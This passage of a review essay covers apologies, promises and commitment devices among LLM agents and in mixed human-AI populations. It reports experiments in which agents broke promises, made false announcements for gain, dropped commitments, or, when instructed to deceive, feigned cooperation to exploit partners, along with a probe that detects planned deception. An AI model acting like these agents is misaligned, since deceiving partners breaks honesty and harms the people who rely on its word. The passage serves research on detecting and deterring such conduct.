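After exploiting its partner, Claude apologized in about 70 per cent of trials if both agents had apologized in the earlier round, but in only 23 per cent if it alone had apologized. This resembles reciprocity, applied to apologies rather than moves. Agents of all four models said they were apologizing to repair trust, but what they did next still varied as much as the table shows.

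### Offering compensation

In the remaining 480 trials, an agent that apologized could also take over some of its partner's penalty points. The game counted penalties instead of earnings, so lower numbers were better. An agent that had exploited its partner had 0 points, and the partner had 10. A transfer of 5 would leave them equal. The table shows what happened after such a round, with 30 trials for each model:

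| Model | Apologies with compensation | Average transfer | Apologizing agent then cooperated | Both then cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5** | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 100% | 29 of 29 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 100% | 8 of 8 |
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 36% | 3 of 14 |
| **Mistral Large 3** | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 60% | 1 of 30 |

In the models of apology, an apologizer has to give up more than a defector saves by defecting. One of the three sets of penalties in this experiment is equivalent to a donation game with *b* = 8 and *c* = 2, in which a defector saves 2. The average transfers were all above 2, so they would have been large enough to discourage repeated defection in that game if the agents had really given up the points.

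The agents saw the adjusted penalties before their next choice, but the trial ended after that choice and the transfer of points didn't affect any later payoff. An agent that offered 5 points lost nothing it could have used, just as it lost nothing by writing "sorry". The experiment therefore shows how models respond to a number described as compensation, but provides little evidence about whether an apology that required a real sacrifice would distinguish honest agents from defectors.

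The agents also decided whether to offer compensation. Both agents cooperated in 9 of 16 trials after a Claude agent apologized without compensation, and less often after one offered it. This doesn't show that compensation harmed cooperation, because the agents that offered it may have differed in other ways, such as in what they wrote. One Claude agent transferred 2 points and proposed that both agents choose Option A, which was defection, and both did.

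The Gemini trials give the best hint that compensation might matter. Gemini agents that exploited their partner and apologized always cooperated afterward, with or without compensation. But their partners cooperated in all 8 trials with compensation and in only 4 of the 22 without it. The messages may also have differed between these trials. Ufeoshi and colleagues could rule out that explanation by keeping the message the same and assigning compensation at random.

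The 29 successes for GPT-5.5 are also weaker evidence than they seem. After an agent had exploited its partner, each model faced only three different situations, one for each set of penalties, ten times each. GPT-5.5 responded very consistently to these three prompts, but that doesn't show how often it would cooperate after 29 different disputes.

The most serious limitation for people who deal with such agents is that each agent's partner ran on the same model. In the trials with compensation, exploited GPT-5.5 agents defected 2 times out of 60, while exploited Mistral agents defected 59 times. Mistral's single success in 30 therefore reflects both how Mistral behaved after apologizing and how unforgiving its partner was. A person might be more forgiving than a Mistral agent, or less forgiving than a GPT-5.5 agent. How often the apologizing agent cooperated is a somewhat better guide for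 a person, but this could also change with a human partner, since agents read their partner's message before they chose.

### An apology that went wrong

It can be hard to tell whether an agent kept its word, as one trial between two Claude agents shows. According to the prompt, the first agent had just defected while the second had cooperated. The first apologized, said it wanted to repair trust, and suggested that they "coordinate on OptionB", the cooperative choice. It then defected by choosing Option A.

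Taken alone, this looks like a trick in which the agent apologized, persuaded its partner to cooperate and exploited it again, but the partner's message makes that less clear. The partner wrongly said that both agents had defected, proposed that they both choose Option A from then on, and added, "I'll cooperate next round", but then chose Option B.

Each agent did what the other had proposed, perhaps because each read the other's message and tried to go along with it. The second agent also seems to have confused the two options, since it promised to cooperate while proposing mutual defection. It then cooperated, which kept its promise but went against its proposal. The trial doesn't show whether the first agent lied, changed its mind or tried to accommodate its partner.

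This confusion occurred in more than one exchange. In the trials with compensation, Mistral agents that had been exploited apologized, wrote about rebuilding trust and encouraged their partner to choose Option A. They then chose Option A themselves in all 30 trials. Option A was defection, but they described it as a way to restore cooperation. Whether they kept their word depends on whether the partner goes by the option they named or by their talk of trust.

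Ufeoshi and colleagues therefore don't treat such mismatches as evidence of deliberate deception. An experiment could reduce the ambiguity by naming the options "cooperate" and "defect", or by checking that agents know which option is which before they send a message. It could then vary whether agents gain from a false promise. If they break their word mainly when they gain by it, confusion is a poor explanation for the mismatches.

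The GPT-5.2 agents that announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one come closest to this standard. They had planned to order something other than what they announced, and an agent gains if the others believe its announcement and order the cheap dish. Yet in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, the same model kept nearly all its promises to people. The game and instructions were different, so the contrast can't show that GPT-5.2 is more honest with humans, but it is evidence against treating dishonesty as a fixed trait of the model.

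### Broken promises without deception

An apparent mismatch between what an AI agent says and what it does is sometimes a measurement error. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) compared the decisions that language models stated with the actions they took. When a program searched the models' free text for the decision, it found a mismatch in 26 per cent of cases for Haiku, a small Anthropic model, and 22 per cent for Google's Flash-Lite. When the models had to put their decision in a labelled field, the mismatch fell to 0.7 and 1.8 per cent. The program had often misread the models' decisions in the free text. Studies that classify apologies and promises by their wording could make the same error.

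Agents also break promises because they forget them, even when they have no reason to deceive anyone. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested agents in group chats, including some using OpenAI models newer than those in the game experiments. Without a policy on how to handle promises, gpt-6-luna in 36 per cent of runs dropped a promise that nobody had cancelled. The rate was 31 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and 64 per cent for a Llama model, but only 8 per cent for two other models.

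Agents can also let the wrong person cancel a promise. Normally, only the person who received a promise can release the person who made it. But without a policy, gpt-6.1-sol dropped its promise in 83 per cent of runs where a peer cancelled it and in every run where a manager did, mostly without asking anyone. Qwen3.8-27B behaved similarly. Such an agent would consistently follow the latest instruction but be unreliable for the person counting on the promise.

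A third kind of promise is impossible to keep from the start. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies agents that promise things their set-up doesn't allow them to do. For example, an agent might offer to act when some later event occurs, although it won't be running by then. Giving the agent every reason to be honest wouldn't prevent such promises unless it also knew what it was able to do.

Asking an agent how committed it is doesn't help identify any of these problems. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), agents based on three models said whether they would follow a set of rules, and another model rated every answer at least 4 out of 5 for commitment. Under pressure, the agents then broke the rules in 2.9 to 6.2 per cent of runs. Those that did had sounded just as committed as those that didn't. These failure rates are far lower than in the games, perhaps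 because these agents had rules to follow, while the agents in both of Shi's studies were told to maximize their own outcome.

### Messages can steady play without being true

Messages may help AI agents cooperate even if nobody checks whether the agents mean them. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Both agents in a pair ran on the same model, one of four small ones that anyone can download. In half the matches, each agent sent its partner a free one-sentence message before choosing a move.

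Agents switched between their two options from one round to the next 64 per cent of the time without messages and 19 per cent of the time with them. In all four games, agents also chose the option that means cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma more often when they could send messages, by 18 to 24 percentage points.

The switching wasn't mainly retaliation. Unlike two tit-for-tat players after a slip, agents running on Qwen 2.5 and Granite 3.3 often switched together, both choosing one option in one round and the other in the next. They did this even in a game where one option was better whatever the partner did. The messages seem to have interrupted a habit that helped neither agent, which could happen without either agent believing a promise. Lorè and colleagues measured whether agents repeated their moves, not whether they did what they had said.

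The improvement also varied by model. Messages reduced switching by 83 percentage points for Qwen and 73 for Granite, but only by 15 for Gemma 2 and 8 for Falcon 3, which switched much less to begin with. Messages increased switching in a few of the versions that described the game as a social or team situation. They might do little to reduce switching in a larger model that already rarely switches.

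AI agents' declarations can be beneficial even when some are false. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) had AI agents compete for resources and declare whom they would attack next. Some declarations were false even when the agents had no explicit permission to lie. Permission made false declarations more common, but the increase was mainly in bluffs and diversions rather than direct betrayals. The declarations still lowered the risk of extinction in the game, although the agents kept attacking each other.

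## What cheap faking does to a mixed population

In the models of apology, a player who apologizes gives up all of γ, and deliberate defectors stay rare as long as γ is larger than what they save by defecting. A machine may lose only part of γ. A person who writes an apology spends time on it and may feel embarrassed, while a language model can write thousands at almost no expense and has no known equivalent of embarrassment. If the apology comes with money, the money may belong to the company that runs the agent. An agent can also lose its reputation, but it escapes that loss if its operator gives it a new account. In the Toronto case, Muse didn't need a new account because the bad rating went to Robb.

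A low signalling cost for honest senders is not a problem in itself. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, proved for a broad class of signalling games that the cost to honest senders does not affect whether honesty is stable. The problem with machines is that false apologies may also cost them little.

### A defector who pays a quarter of the cost

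The following numbers are an illustration, not a result from a published model. Here *b* = 2, *c* = 1 and γ = 2, with no noise or arrangement cost. Honest players always cooperate and accept every apology. Defectors defect every round and apologize to any partner who cooperated. Two honest players earn 1 point each per round, while two defectors earn 0 because neither owes the other an apology. Players copy whoever earns more, and anyone who copies a defector gets the same discount on apologies, for example by using the same company's agent.

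A defector takes 2 points from an honest partner. If it then gives up all of γ, it ends with 0. If it gives up only a quarter, it ends with 1.5, which is more than honest players earn with each other. What happens to the population depends on what the victim receives:

| What the defector gives up | What the victim receives | Honest player earns against a defector | Defector earns against an honest player | Result |
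|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 2 | 1 | 0 | Honest players take over |
| **2** | 0 | −1 | 0 | Whichever type starts with more than half |
| **0.5** | 2 (an operator adds 1.5) | 1 | 1.5 | Two thirds honest |
| **0.5** | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | Defectors take over |
| **0.5** | 0 | −1 | 1.5 | Defectors take over |

In the third row, an honest player earns 1 point whoever its partner is. A defector earns 1.5 points from an honest partner and nothing from another defector, so it averages 1.5*x* points if honest players make up a share *x* of the population. The two do equally well when *x* is two thirds. Defectors spread when the honest share is above that, and decline when it is below, because they meet each other too often.

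Everyone in this mixture earns 1 point per round, as much as in a fully honest population, but a third of that comes from the operators who top up the apologies. The operators would lose much more if defectors also apologized to each other. Each defector would then receive 2 points and give up 0.5, earning 1.5 from every partner, and the honest players would disappear. An operator that compensates victims therefore has to check that the victim cooperated.

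In the last two rows, nobody makes up the difference and honest players always earn less than defectors, so a discount on apologies does much more harm when victims bear the loss.

A higher γ would restore the deterrent, because a defector that gives up only a quarter of γ does worse than an honest player once γ is above 4. But people would still give up the full amount, so an honest person whose mistake saved 1 point would have to give up more than 4 to apologize. A γ that high could discourage people from apologizing at all.

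Biologists have studied similar lasting mixtures of honest and dishonest signallers. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, simulated a game in which a child, either needy or healthy, can signal to a parent who wants to feed only a needy child. If signalling harms the child enough, only needy children do it. If it does too little harm to deter healthy children, they also signal when parents trust the signal. Parents then do better to ignore it, which reduces the benefit of sending it. The population circles around a mixture in which some children signal falsely, some parents ignore the signal, and the signal still carries some information.

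When the simulation offered both a high-cost and a low-cost signal, populations were far more likely to end up partly honest than fully honest. This partly honest mixture evolved most easily when the signal's cost was low, but not extremely low. As the cost approached zero, the mixture approached a state in which parents never respond. People may also settle on partial honesty. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* describes a laboratory experiment by Rubin and colleagues in which players with conflicting interests developed partly informative communication.

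In the two-thirds example, by contrast, honest players accept every apology, and they can do so because someone compensates them. Without compensation, people would be more likely to respond as the parents did and start ignoring machine apologies.

### Whom people copy

In the example, anyone who copies a defector also gets its reduced γ. A person who copied only the machine's behaviour would face the full γ and get a payoff of 0. Models of mixed populations therefore need a rule for whether people imitate machines, and much of what they predict depends on that rule.

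*Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) models people who play a single-round prisoner's dilemma with each other and with a fixed number of AI agents. "Samaritan" agents cooperate with everyone. "Discriminatory" agents always know whether they have met a cooperator or a defector, and cooperate only with cooperators.

Samaritans give *b* to everybody, so a defector still earns *c* more than a cooperator. They help only because people sometimes copy a Samaritan although cooperating earns less. A discriminatory agent is never a role model, because it does whatever the person facing it does. It helps by making cooperation pay. For a very large population with *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, the model's equations imply that all the people end up cooperating once AI agents make up more than these shares of the population:

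| Strength of imitation (β) | Samaritan agents | Discriminatory agents |
|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | 10% | 50% |
| **1** | 63% | 50% |
| **5** | 99% | 50% |

The Samaritan column follows from 1 − e^(−β*c*) and the other from *c*/*b*. Booker and colleagues found the same pattern in populations of 100 people. Samaritans did better when people hardly reacted to differences in earnings, and discriminatory agents did better when people reacted strongly.

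Easy faking is a particular threat to the discriminatory agents. If they mistook a quarter of defectors for cooperators, the share of them needed would rise from 50 to 67 per cent, and if they mistook half, no share would be enough. Samaritans don't have to tell defectors from cooperators, but they don't make defection less profitable either.

In the journal version of this work, *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma*, Zimmaro, Miranda and colleagues (2024) report that when people can tell humans and machines apart, cooperation rises if people disregard how much the machines earn. This makes sense for Samaritans, because at β = 5 a defector who considers earnings copies a Samaritan less than 1 per cent of the time, while one who ignores them does so half the time. The optimistic result therefore depends on people imitating machines without considering whether doing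 so earns them more.

If people imitate only each other, generous machines can make them contribute less. *The art of compensation* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2022) models groups of six who lose everything with 90 per cent probability unless enough members contribute. When three contributors are enough and three machines always contribute, the human-like players have no reason to contribute, and they contribute more if the machines do not. Machines that always contribute increase the human-like players' contributions only when the target is hard to reach, such as five contributors out of six.

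Terrucha and colleagues cite an experiment that fits this. Groups of three people and three AI agents avoided the loss no more often than groups of six people, even though the agents had been successful in earlier groups. The people in the mixed groups earned more, and the agents' contributions had partly replaced theirs.

Machines can also influence people by refusing bad offers. Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a share of 1 point and both players get nothing if the receiver refuses. Proposers offered either 0.5 or 0.1, and receivers accepted either any offer or only 0.5. The 100 people in each role copied only players in the same role, whether human or machine.

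AI receivers that insisted on a fair offer increased fairness more than AI proposers that always made one. Strict receivers make low offers less profitable, while fair proposers give receivers no reason to be strict, because strict and lenient receivers earn the same from a fair offer. When earnings had only a weak effect on people's behavior, a single strict AI receiver was enough to make both proposers and receivers fair.

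Song and colleagues report that about 58 strict machines were needed under very strong selection, which is probably too low. With 58 strict machines among 100 lenient people, a low offer still earns 0.57 points on average, while a fair one earns 0.5. Low offers earn less than fair ones only when there are more than 80 strict machines.

The model also included an AI proposer that made a fair offer only to receivers who would refuse a low one. It worked better than either of the simpler machines because it rewarded people for being strict. However, it had to know each receiver's minimum acceptable offer in advance, and receivers could not pretend to have a higher minimum, as people often do in real negotiations.

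In *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, Hintze and Adami (2024) compared three rules for machines in groups of five. Without machines, a player who contributes 1 point gets at least that point back only if the multiplier *r* is at least 5, because the player receives a fifth of the multiplied point. This threshold stayed the same when the machines always contributed and when the players controlled them. Players who controlled the machines had them contribute, which took no points from the players, and continued to defect themselves.

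Under the third rule, machines copied the player at the centre of the group. If a fraction ρ of that player's *k* neighbours are such machines, contributing pays when

*r* ≥ (*k* + 1)/(ρ*k* + 1).

With four neighbours, half of them machines, the threshold falls from 5 to about 1.7. Because the two machines copy the player, a player who contributes adds three points to the pot instead of one, and a player who defects withdraws all three. This works only if the machines copy what the player does rather than what the player announces, since a player could announce a contribution and keep the point.

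These models make different assumptions about imitation and about what machines know:

| Machine | Whom people copy | What the machine must know |
|---|---|---|
| **Samaritan** (Booker and colleagues) | People and machines | Nothing |
| **Discriminatory** (Booker and colleagues) | In effect, only people | Whether its partner cooperates |
| **Fixed contributor** (Terrucha and colleagues) | Only people | Nothing |
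| **Strict receiver** (Song and colleagues) | People and machines in the same role | Only the offer |
| **Selective proposer** (Song and colleagues) | People and machines in the same role | The receiver's minimum |
| **Mirroring agent** (Hintze and Adami) | Only people | How likely the player is to cooperate |

The number of these machines is fixed in the model, so low earnings never drive any of them out. This again spares them some of the consequences of their choices, which helps here because a strict machine can refuse a low offer, and a discriminatory one can punish a defector, without becoming rarer. Outside the model, a company might withdraw an agent that loses money.

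Real machines are also less independent of each other than the models assume. In their review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) point out that one company may own and coordinate many agents, and that models of mixed populations are still too little connected to experiments. The experiment by Wang and colleagues is a reason for caution about Samaritans in particular, since students cooperated less with AI agents that always cooperated than with agents that also looked after their own interests.

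### Agents that feign cooperation

None of the machines in these models says one thing and does another. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) studied some that do, in games between AI agents with no human players. All the agents ran on Gemma-3-12B, a small Google model, and differed in one part of their instructions. Neutral agents were told to maximize their payoff, benevolent agents to avoid deceiving or exploiting others, and deceptive agents to mislead.

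Pairs played 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in which each move had a 10 per cent chance of being reversed. Each player earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 and the other earned 0. In half the games, after choosing its move, each agent also wrote a free one-sentence message that its partner read before the next round. A message after a defection could serve as an excuse or an apology.

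Deceptive agents broke 84 per cent of their cooperative promises, compared with about 1 per cent for neutral agents and none for benevolent ones. Messages still put deceptive agents at a disadvantage. Neutral agents returned to cooperation after a mutual defection 22 per cent of the time with messages and 9 per cent without, so honest pairs recovered more often. Deceptive agents averaged 1.63 points a round against benevolent agents, which averaged 1.90 with each other.

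Tirapongprasert and colleagues then used these payoffs to calculate which type would spread if agents copied more successful ones. Without messages, a population of deceivers could resist the other types in 26 per cent of the resampled estimates. With messages, the deceivers always died out, and benevolent agents usually replaced them.

This result favors honesty more than it favors cooperation. Even with messages, the benevolent agents intended to cooperate in only a third of rounds. Two agents that always meant to cooperate would have earned about 2.9 points a round with that much noise, well above 1.90.

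Deceivers did much better in a game for four players, who chose each round between harvesting apples and cleaning up the pollution that stops apples from growing. The table shows average points per round for one deceptive agent among three benevolent ones:

| | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| **Deceptive agent** | 3.76 | 7.13 |
| **Each benevolent agent** | 2.14 | 1.38 |

In 43 per cent of the rounds in which it harvested, the deceptive agent had promised to clean, and the other agents cleaned more when messages were allowed. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent could respond to a broken promise by defecting against the partner who broke it. In this game, an agent that stopped cleaning would have hurt everyone, and the group had no way to stop a cheat from harvesting apples.

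The deceivers in both games followed instructions to deceive, so the results don't show how often deceivers would arise without such instructions. The population calculation covers only the prisoner's dilemma, but the payoffs in the four-player game suggest that free messages could help deceivers spread wherever a group can't exclude them.

### When AI began writing job applications

Outside the laboratory, economists have studied job applications, which employers used to judge partly by the effort behind them. A cover letter describes a worker's ability instead of promising cooperation, but like a costly apology, it is informative only if a good one is harder for some senders to produce than for others.

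Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a website where workers bid for short projects. They used a language model to measure how closely each application fitted the job. Before AI writing tools became common, raising this measure by one standard deviation improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value a close fit, because workers who put more effort into an application were also more likely to complete the job.

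After AI tools spread, employers valued tailored applications much less, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a worker would finish the job. Among applications written with the website's own AI tool, those that took more effort were less tailored.

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied that tool's introduction in April 2023 using more than 5 million applications for jobs in internet marketing and in PHP, a programming language for websites. Access to the tool made workers' letters more tailored, and the weakest writers gained most. The correlation between tailoring and hearing back from the employer then fell by 52 per cent.

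Only about 17 per cent of letters came from the tool, yet the correlation also fell for the other letters. Employers couldn't tell which letters the tool had written, so workers who wrote their own lost some of the benefit. Some of those workers may have used GPT-4, which had come out a month earlier, and the before-and-after comparison can't fully separate its effect from the tool's. The drop was larger among experienced employers, which suggests that people learn to discount a signal as they see more of it.

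Employers relied more on reputation, which is harder to fake. The correlation between a worker's reputation score on the website and hearing back rose by 22 per cent. This favours established workers over newcomers, and reputation may be a poor replacement for the application as a sign of ability. Galdin and Silbert estimate that everything employers could see about a worker apart from the application and the bid, including reputation, explained only about 3 per cent of the differences in ability.

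They also simulated a market in which applications carry no information. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often, while total hiring fell by only 1.5 per cent. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring or completed jobs after the tool appeared. The two results are compatible, because a market can make as many matches as before even if the matches are worse.

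Apologies may be losing value in the same way. LawFuel's *Judge vs ChatGPT* describes a New Zealand woman who was sentenced in February 2026 for arson and other offences after writing letters of apology to the judge and the victims. ABA Journal's *Judge skeptical over remorse of defendant who used AI* reports that Judge Tom Gilbert asked two AI tools for a letter of remorse and saw that hers resembled the results. Gilbert did not object to her using AI, but said a computer-generated letter was little help in judging whether remorse was genuine. He reduced her sentence by 5 per cent for remorse, half of what her lawyer had asked for.

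We can't tell from one case what she would have received if she had written the letter in her own words. Judges may have similar doubts about references. The Irish Examiner's *'Go back to ChatGPT to get a better reference than that'* (2026) takes its title from a remark another judge made to a man in court that October.

All of these senders were people using AI to write for them, so a reader could still suppose that someone meant the words. When an agent apologizes on its own initiative, it is uncertain whether anyone means the apology.

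### Why machines may be easier to read than people

AI agents could also be easier to judge than people. An operator can record everything an agent says and does, and a tester can put the same agent in the same situation repeatedly without it remembering the earlier trials, as a person would. If an agent breaks one promise in ten, someone who meets it once will probably notice nothing, but 50 independent test runs have a 99.5 per cent chance of revealing at least one broken promise.

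Such a record is more useful when the agents are exact copies. If a thousand customers deal with the same agent, what one of them learns about it applies to all the others, whereas one person's honesty is weak evidence of another's. Predictability can also help people cooperate, as it seems to have done in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, where GPT-5.2 stated a simple rule and followed it.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues recorded the internal activity of their deceptive agents in 1,261 rounds in which an agent promised to cooperate. The agent had meant to defect in all but 25 of these, in which it had meant to cooperate but noise changed its move. A simple classifier trained on the internal activity separated the two kinds of round perfectly, whereas one trained on the agent's written reasoning did no better than chance.

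The recordings were taken as the agent was stating its move, so the classifier may have detected the word "defect" about to be output rather than a plan to deceive. It might also fail elsewhere, since the data included only 25 honest cases, all from one model. Still, anyone with access to such recordings could learn of a broken promise before the move took effect, which is impossible with a human partner.

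The partner in a deal rarely has such access. The company that runs an agent controls its logs and internal workings, and may not want to reveal that the agent cheats. The buyer in Toronto saw only the messages. Test results also carry over poorly between situations. Shi and colleagues found that the same models kept commitments in some games and broke them in others.

The benevolent Gemma agents, which kept all their promises, and the deceptive ones, which broke most of theirs, were the same model with different instructions. Someone who had tested one would have learned nothing reliable about the other. To rely on a test, a partner would need to know that it covered both the model and its instructions, and that the operator hadn't changed either since.

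## Devices that could make a machine's word binding

A person who can't test an agent or see its logs may still be able to rely on it, if its owner would lose by letting it break its word. In the commitment models, an institution makes defectors pay a penalty, which has to exceed *c* + 3ε/4. Real agents need a device that does the same job, and there are several candidates:

| Device | What is at stake | Who checks performance | Who collects the penalty |
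|---|---|---|---|
| **Deposit** | Money paid in advance | The outsider who holds it | The same outsider |
| **Software contract** | Money locked in a program | The program, using the data it receives | The program |
| **Programs that read each other** | The partner's cooperation | The computer that runs both | Nobody, because the partner simply defects |
| **Lasting identity** | The owner's reputation | Past partners | Future partners, by staying away |
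| **Legal liability** | The owner's money | A court | The court, if the victim sues |

None of them depends on whether the agent is sincere.

### Deposits and software contracts

A deposit works even if the agent owns nothing. Before the deal, the agent's owner pays money to a third party, such as an escrow company, which passes it to the partner if the agent breaks the agreement. The deposit has to meet the same condition as the penalty it replaces.

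A smart contract replaces the outsider with a program that holds the money and pays it out under conditions written in its code. Such contracts usually run on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party can change. Chan, Wei and colleagues point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) that one agent can publish a contract for another to inspect, just as people can, so the core technology needs little adaptation.

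They see the main difficulty in agreements that depend on facts outside the blockchain. A program can check whether a payment has arrived, but not whether a seller opened the door. Somebody has to supply that fact, and whoever does effectively decides who gets the money.

Suppose the contract receives a wrong report with probability *e*, whatever the player did. A cooperator gives up *c* and loses the deposit *D* with probability *e*, while a defector loses it with probability 1 − *e*. Leaving aside the arrangement cost, cooperating is better only if *D*(1 − 2*e*) > *c*. With *c* = 1:

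| Wrong reports | Deposit must exceed | Honest player's average loss at that deposit |
|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 1 | 0 |
| **10%** | 1.25 | 0.13 |
| **25%** | 2 | 0.5 |
| **40%** | 5 | 2 |

A larger deposit can make up for unreliable reports, but honest players then lose more when a report is wrong. If reports are wrong half the time, no deposit is large enough.

People may also falsify the report. If a buyer can collect the deposit by claiming that nobody answered the door, a buyer who never left home can make the same claim. The buyer and seller could instead each put down $10 and get the money back only if the seller's phone scans a code on the buyer's phone. Neither would gain by lying about the meeting, but a buyer who showed up when the seller didn't would also lose $10.

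Chan and colleagues also warn that owners can get around some commitments. If a commitment works by changing an agent to perform a certain action, the owner can shut the agent down before it acts. Money locked in advance is safer because the contract can pay it out without the agent.

### Contracts that agents negotiate themselves

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can write useful contracts with each other. Two agents running on the same language model crossed a four-by-four board of coloured squares, and each move used up a chip of the square's colour. One agent started with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones, which meant many routes required chips that only the other agent had. An agent that reached the goal scored 20 points plus 5 for every chip it had left, and an agent that didn't reach it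 scored nothing.

In the main version, agents could promise to pay for each other's moves, but nothing forced them to do so. The share of promises broken ranged from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen-3-30B, including cases in which an agent had run out of the right chips.

In some games, the agents could first negotiate a contract. In one version, written in code, another language model acted as judge and turned the conversation into a list of squares and which agent would supply the chip for each. Once both agents accepted the list, the game transferred the chips automatically, and an agent that couldn't supply a chip it owed scored zero. In a second version, in natural language, the judge kept the whole conversation and reread it at every turn to decide whether the agreement covered the move. In a third, also in code, the agents agreed to share the points they would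 get for reaching the goal.

Across the six models, pairs earned 77 per cent of the highest possible joint score without a contract and 89 per cent with the coded list of squares. The difference between code and natural language was clearest on boards where each agent needed the other's chips:

| Contract | Both agents reached the goal |
|---|---|
| **None** | 61% |
| **Natural language** | 46% |
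| **List of squares in code** | 79% |

The natural-language contracts covered as many squares as the coded lists, about 2.6 per game, although the two agents needed four chips from each other in total. The agents had to arrange the rest during play, and those with natural-language contracts proposed about half as many further deals as those with coded lists. They also cited the existing contract in 94 per cent of their refusals, compared with 74 per cent for agents with coded lists. The vagueness of the natural-language contracts seems to have made agents think they had already settled everything.

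On boards where only one agent needed help, the coded list raised that agent's average score by 68 per cent and did not significantly change the stronger agent's score. A purely self-interested stronger agent would have had little reason to sign, but across all boards and contract types, the agents accepted contracts 86 per cent of the time.

The game enforced every contract automatically and without charge, so the experiment shows what agents can do with an enforcer but not how they could get one. Most models played each board only once under each type of contract, and no people took part, so it is also unclear whether a person would get fair terms from such an agent.

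Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, studied simpler AI agents that learn by trial and error. In each round, every agent proposes its own move, sees the others' proposals and decides whether to commit. If all of them commit, the game carries out the proposed moves. If any agent declines, they all choose their moves freely.

One of their games was the donation game with *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, except that each player also lost 2 points per round. The agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it almost every time. Whenever they failed to agree, they defected, so learning to use the device hadn't made them any more cooperative without it. They also learned to refuse plans in which only they would cooperate and accept plans in which only the partner would.

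In another game, a player could gain 2 points only if the other lost 1, so no agreement about a single round could benefit both. When the agents could commit to several rounds at once, they learned to take turns, which earns each half a point per round on average.

No agent in these games could break a commitment, so the games needed no penalty. Outside a simulation, someone would have to control both agents' moves to provide the same guarantee.

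### Programs that read each other

Agents could do without a penalty if each could see in advance what the other would do. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, imagined two players who each give a program to a shared computer instead of choosing a move. Each program can read the other's text before it selects a move. One possible program cooperates if the other program is identical to it, and defects otherwise. With *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, the player in each row earns:

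| | Partner submits the matching program | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Matching program** | 1 | 0 |
| **Always defect** | 0 | 0 |
| **Always cooperate** | −1 | −1 |

If Ben submits the matching program, Ana gets 1 point by submitting it too and at most 0 by submitting anything else. Neither can gain by switching, so they cooperate even in a single round. Mimicry, which defeated the secret handshake, doesn't work here because the signal is the entire program, so a player who copies it also copies the rule to cooperate.

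Tennenholtz's programs compare each other's text, however, so a single extra space would make two otherwise identical programs defect against each other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* describes his equilibria as "very brittle" and recommends programs that run each other instead. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a program that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise does whatever the partner's program would do against it. The small probability keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. If it is 5 per cent, the program loses only 0.05 points on average to an unconditional defector. The program behaves much like tit-for-tat but doesn't need a second round.

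AI agents built on language models are much harder to read than these programs, because their behaviour depends on billions of numbers that mean little to a reader. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that agents write their strategies as ordinary code, which other language models can interpret approximately. This code would then choose the agents' moves.

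Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models can predict a program's behaviour from its code. They showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right in 88 per cent of cases when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and in 84 per cent when they scrambled every name in the code. Newer models would probably do better, but a cheat needs to find only one program that the model misjudges.

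Readable code didn't always favour honest agents either. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner instructed agents running on the model Kimi K2 to be cooperative, deceptive or selfish, and had them write programs to play against each other. They then calculated which type would spread. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents could last, but so could a population of deceptive ones. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the selfish agents took over.

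Reading a program helps only if that program is the one that runs and its choice takes effect. Tennenholtz notes that the shared computer need not be the authority that carries out the moves. A partner therefore still has to trust whoever runs the computer and whoever carries out the moves.

### Lasting identities tied to an owner

Chan and colleagues propose linking agents to a legally responsible person or company, as a number plate links a car to its driver. Each running copy of an agent could also have its own ID, with certificates describing the tools it can use or how closely it is supervised. Separate IDs matter because the same model can be honest under one set of instructions and deceptive under another.

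To keep cheats from returning under a new ID, partners have to either treat newcomers more cautiously, for example by asking for a larger deposit, or insist on knowing that the agent has an owner who can't change identity so easily. Extra caution makes it harder for honest newcomers to get started.

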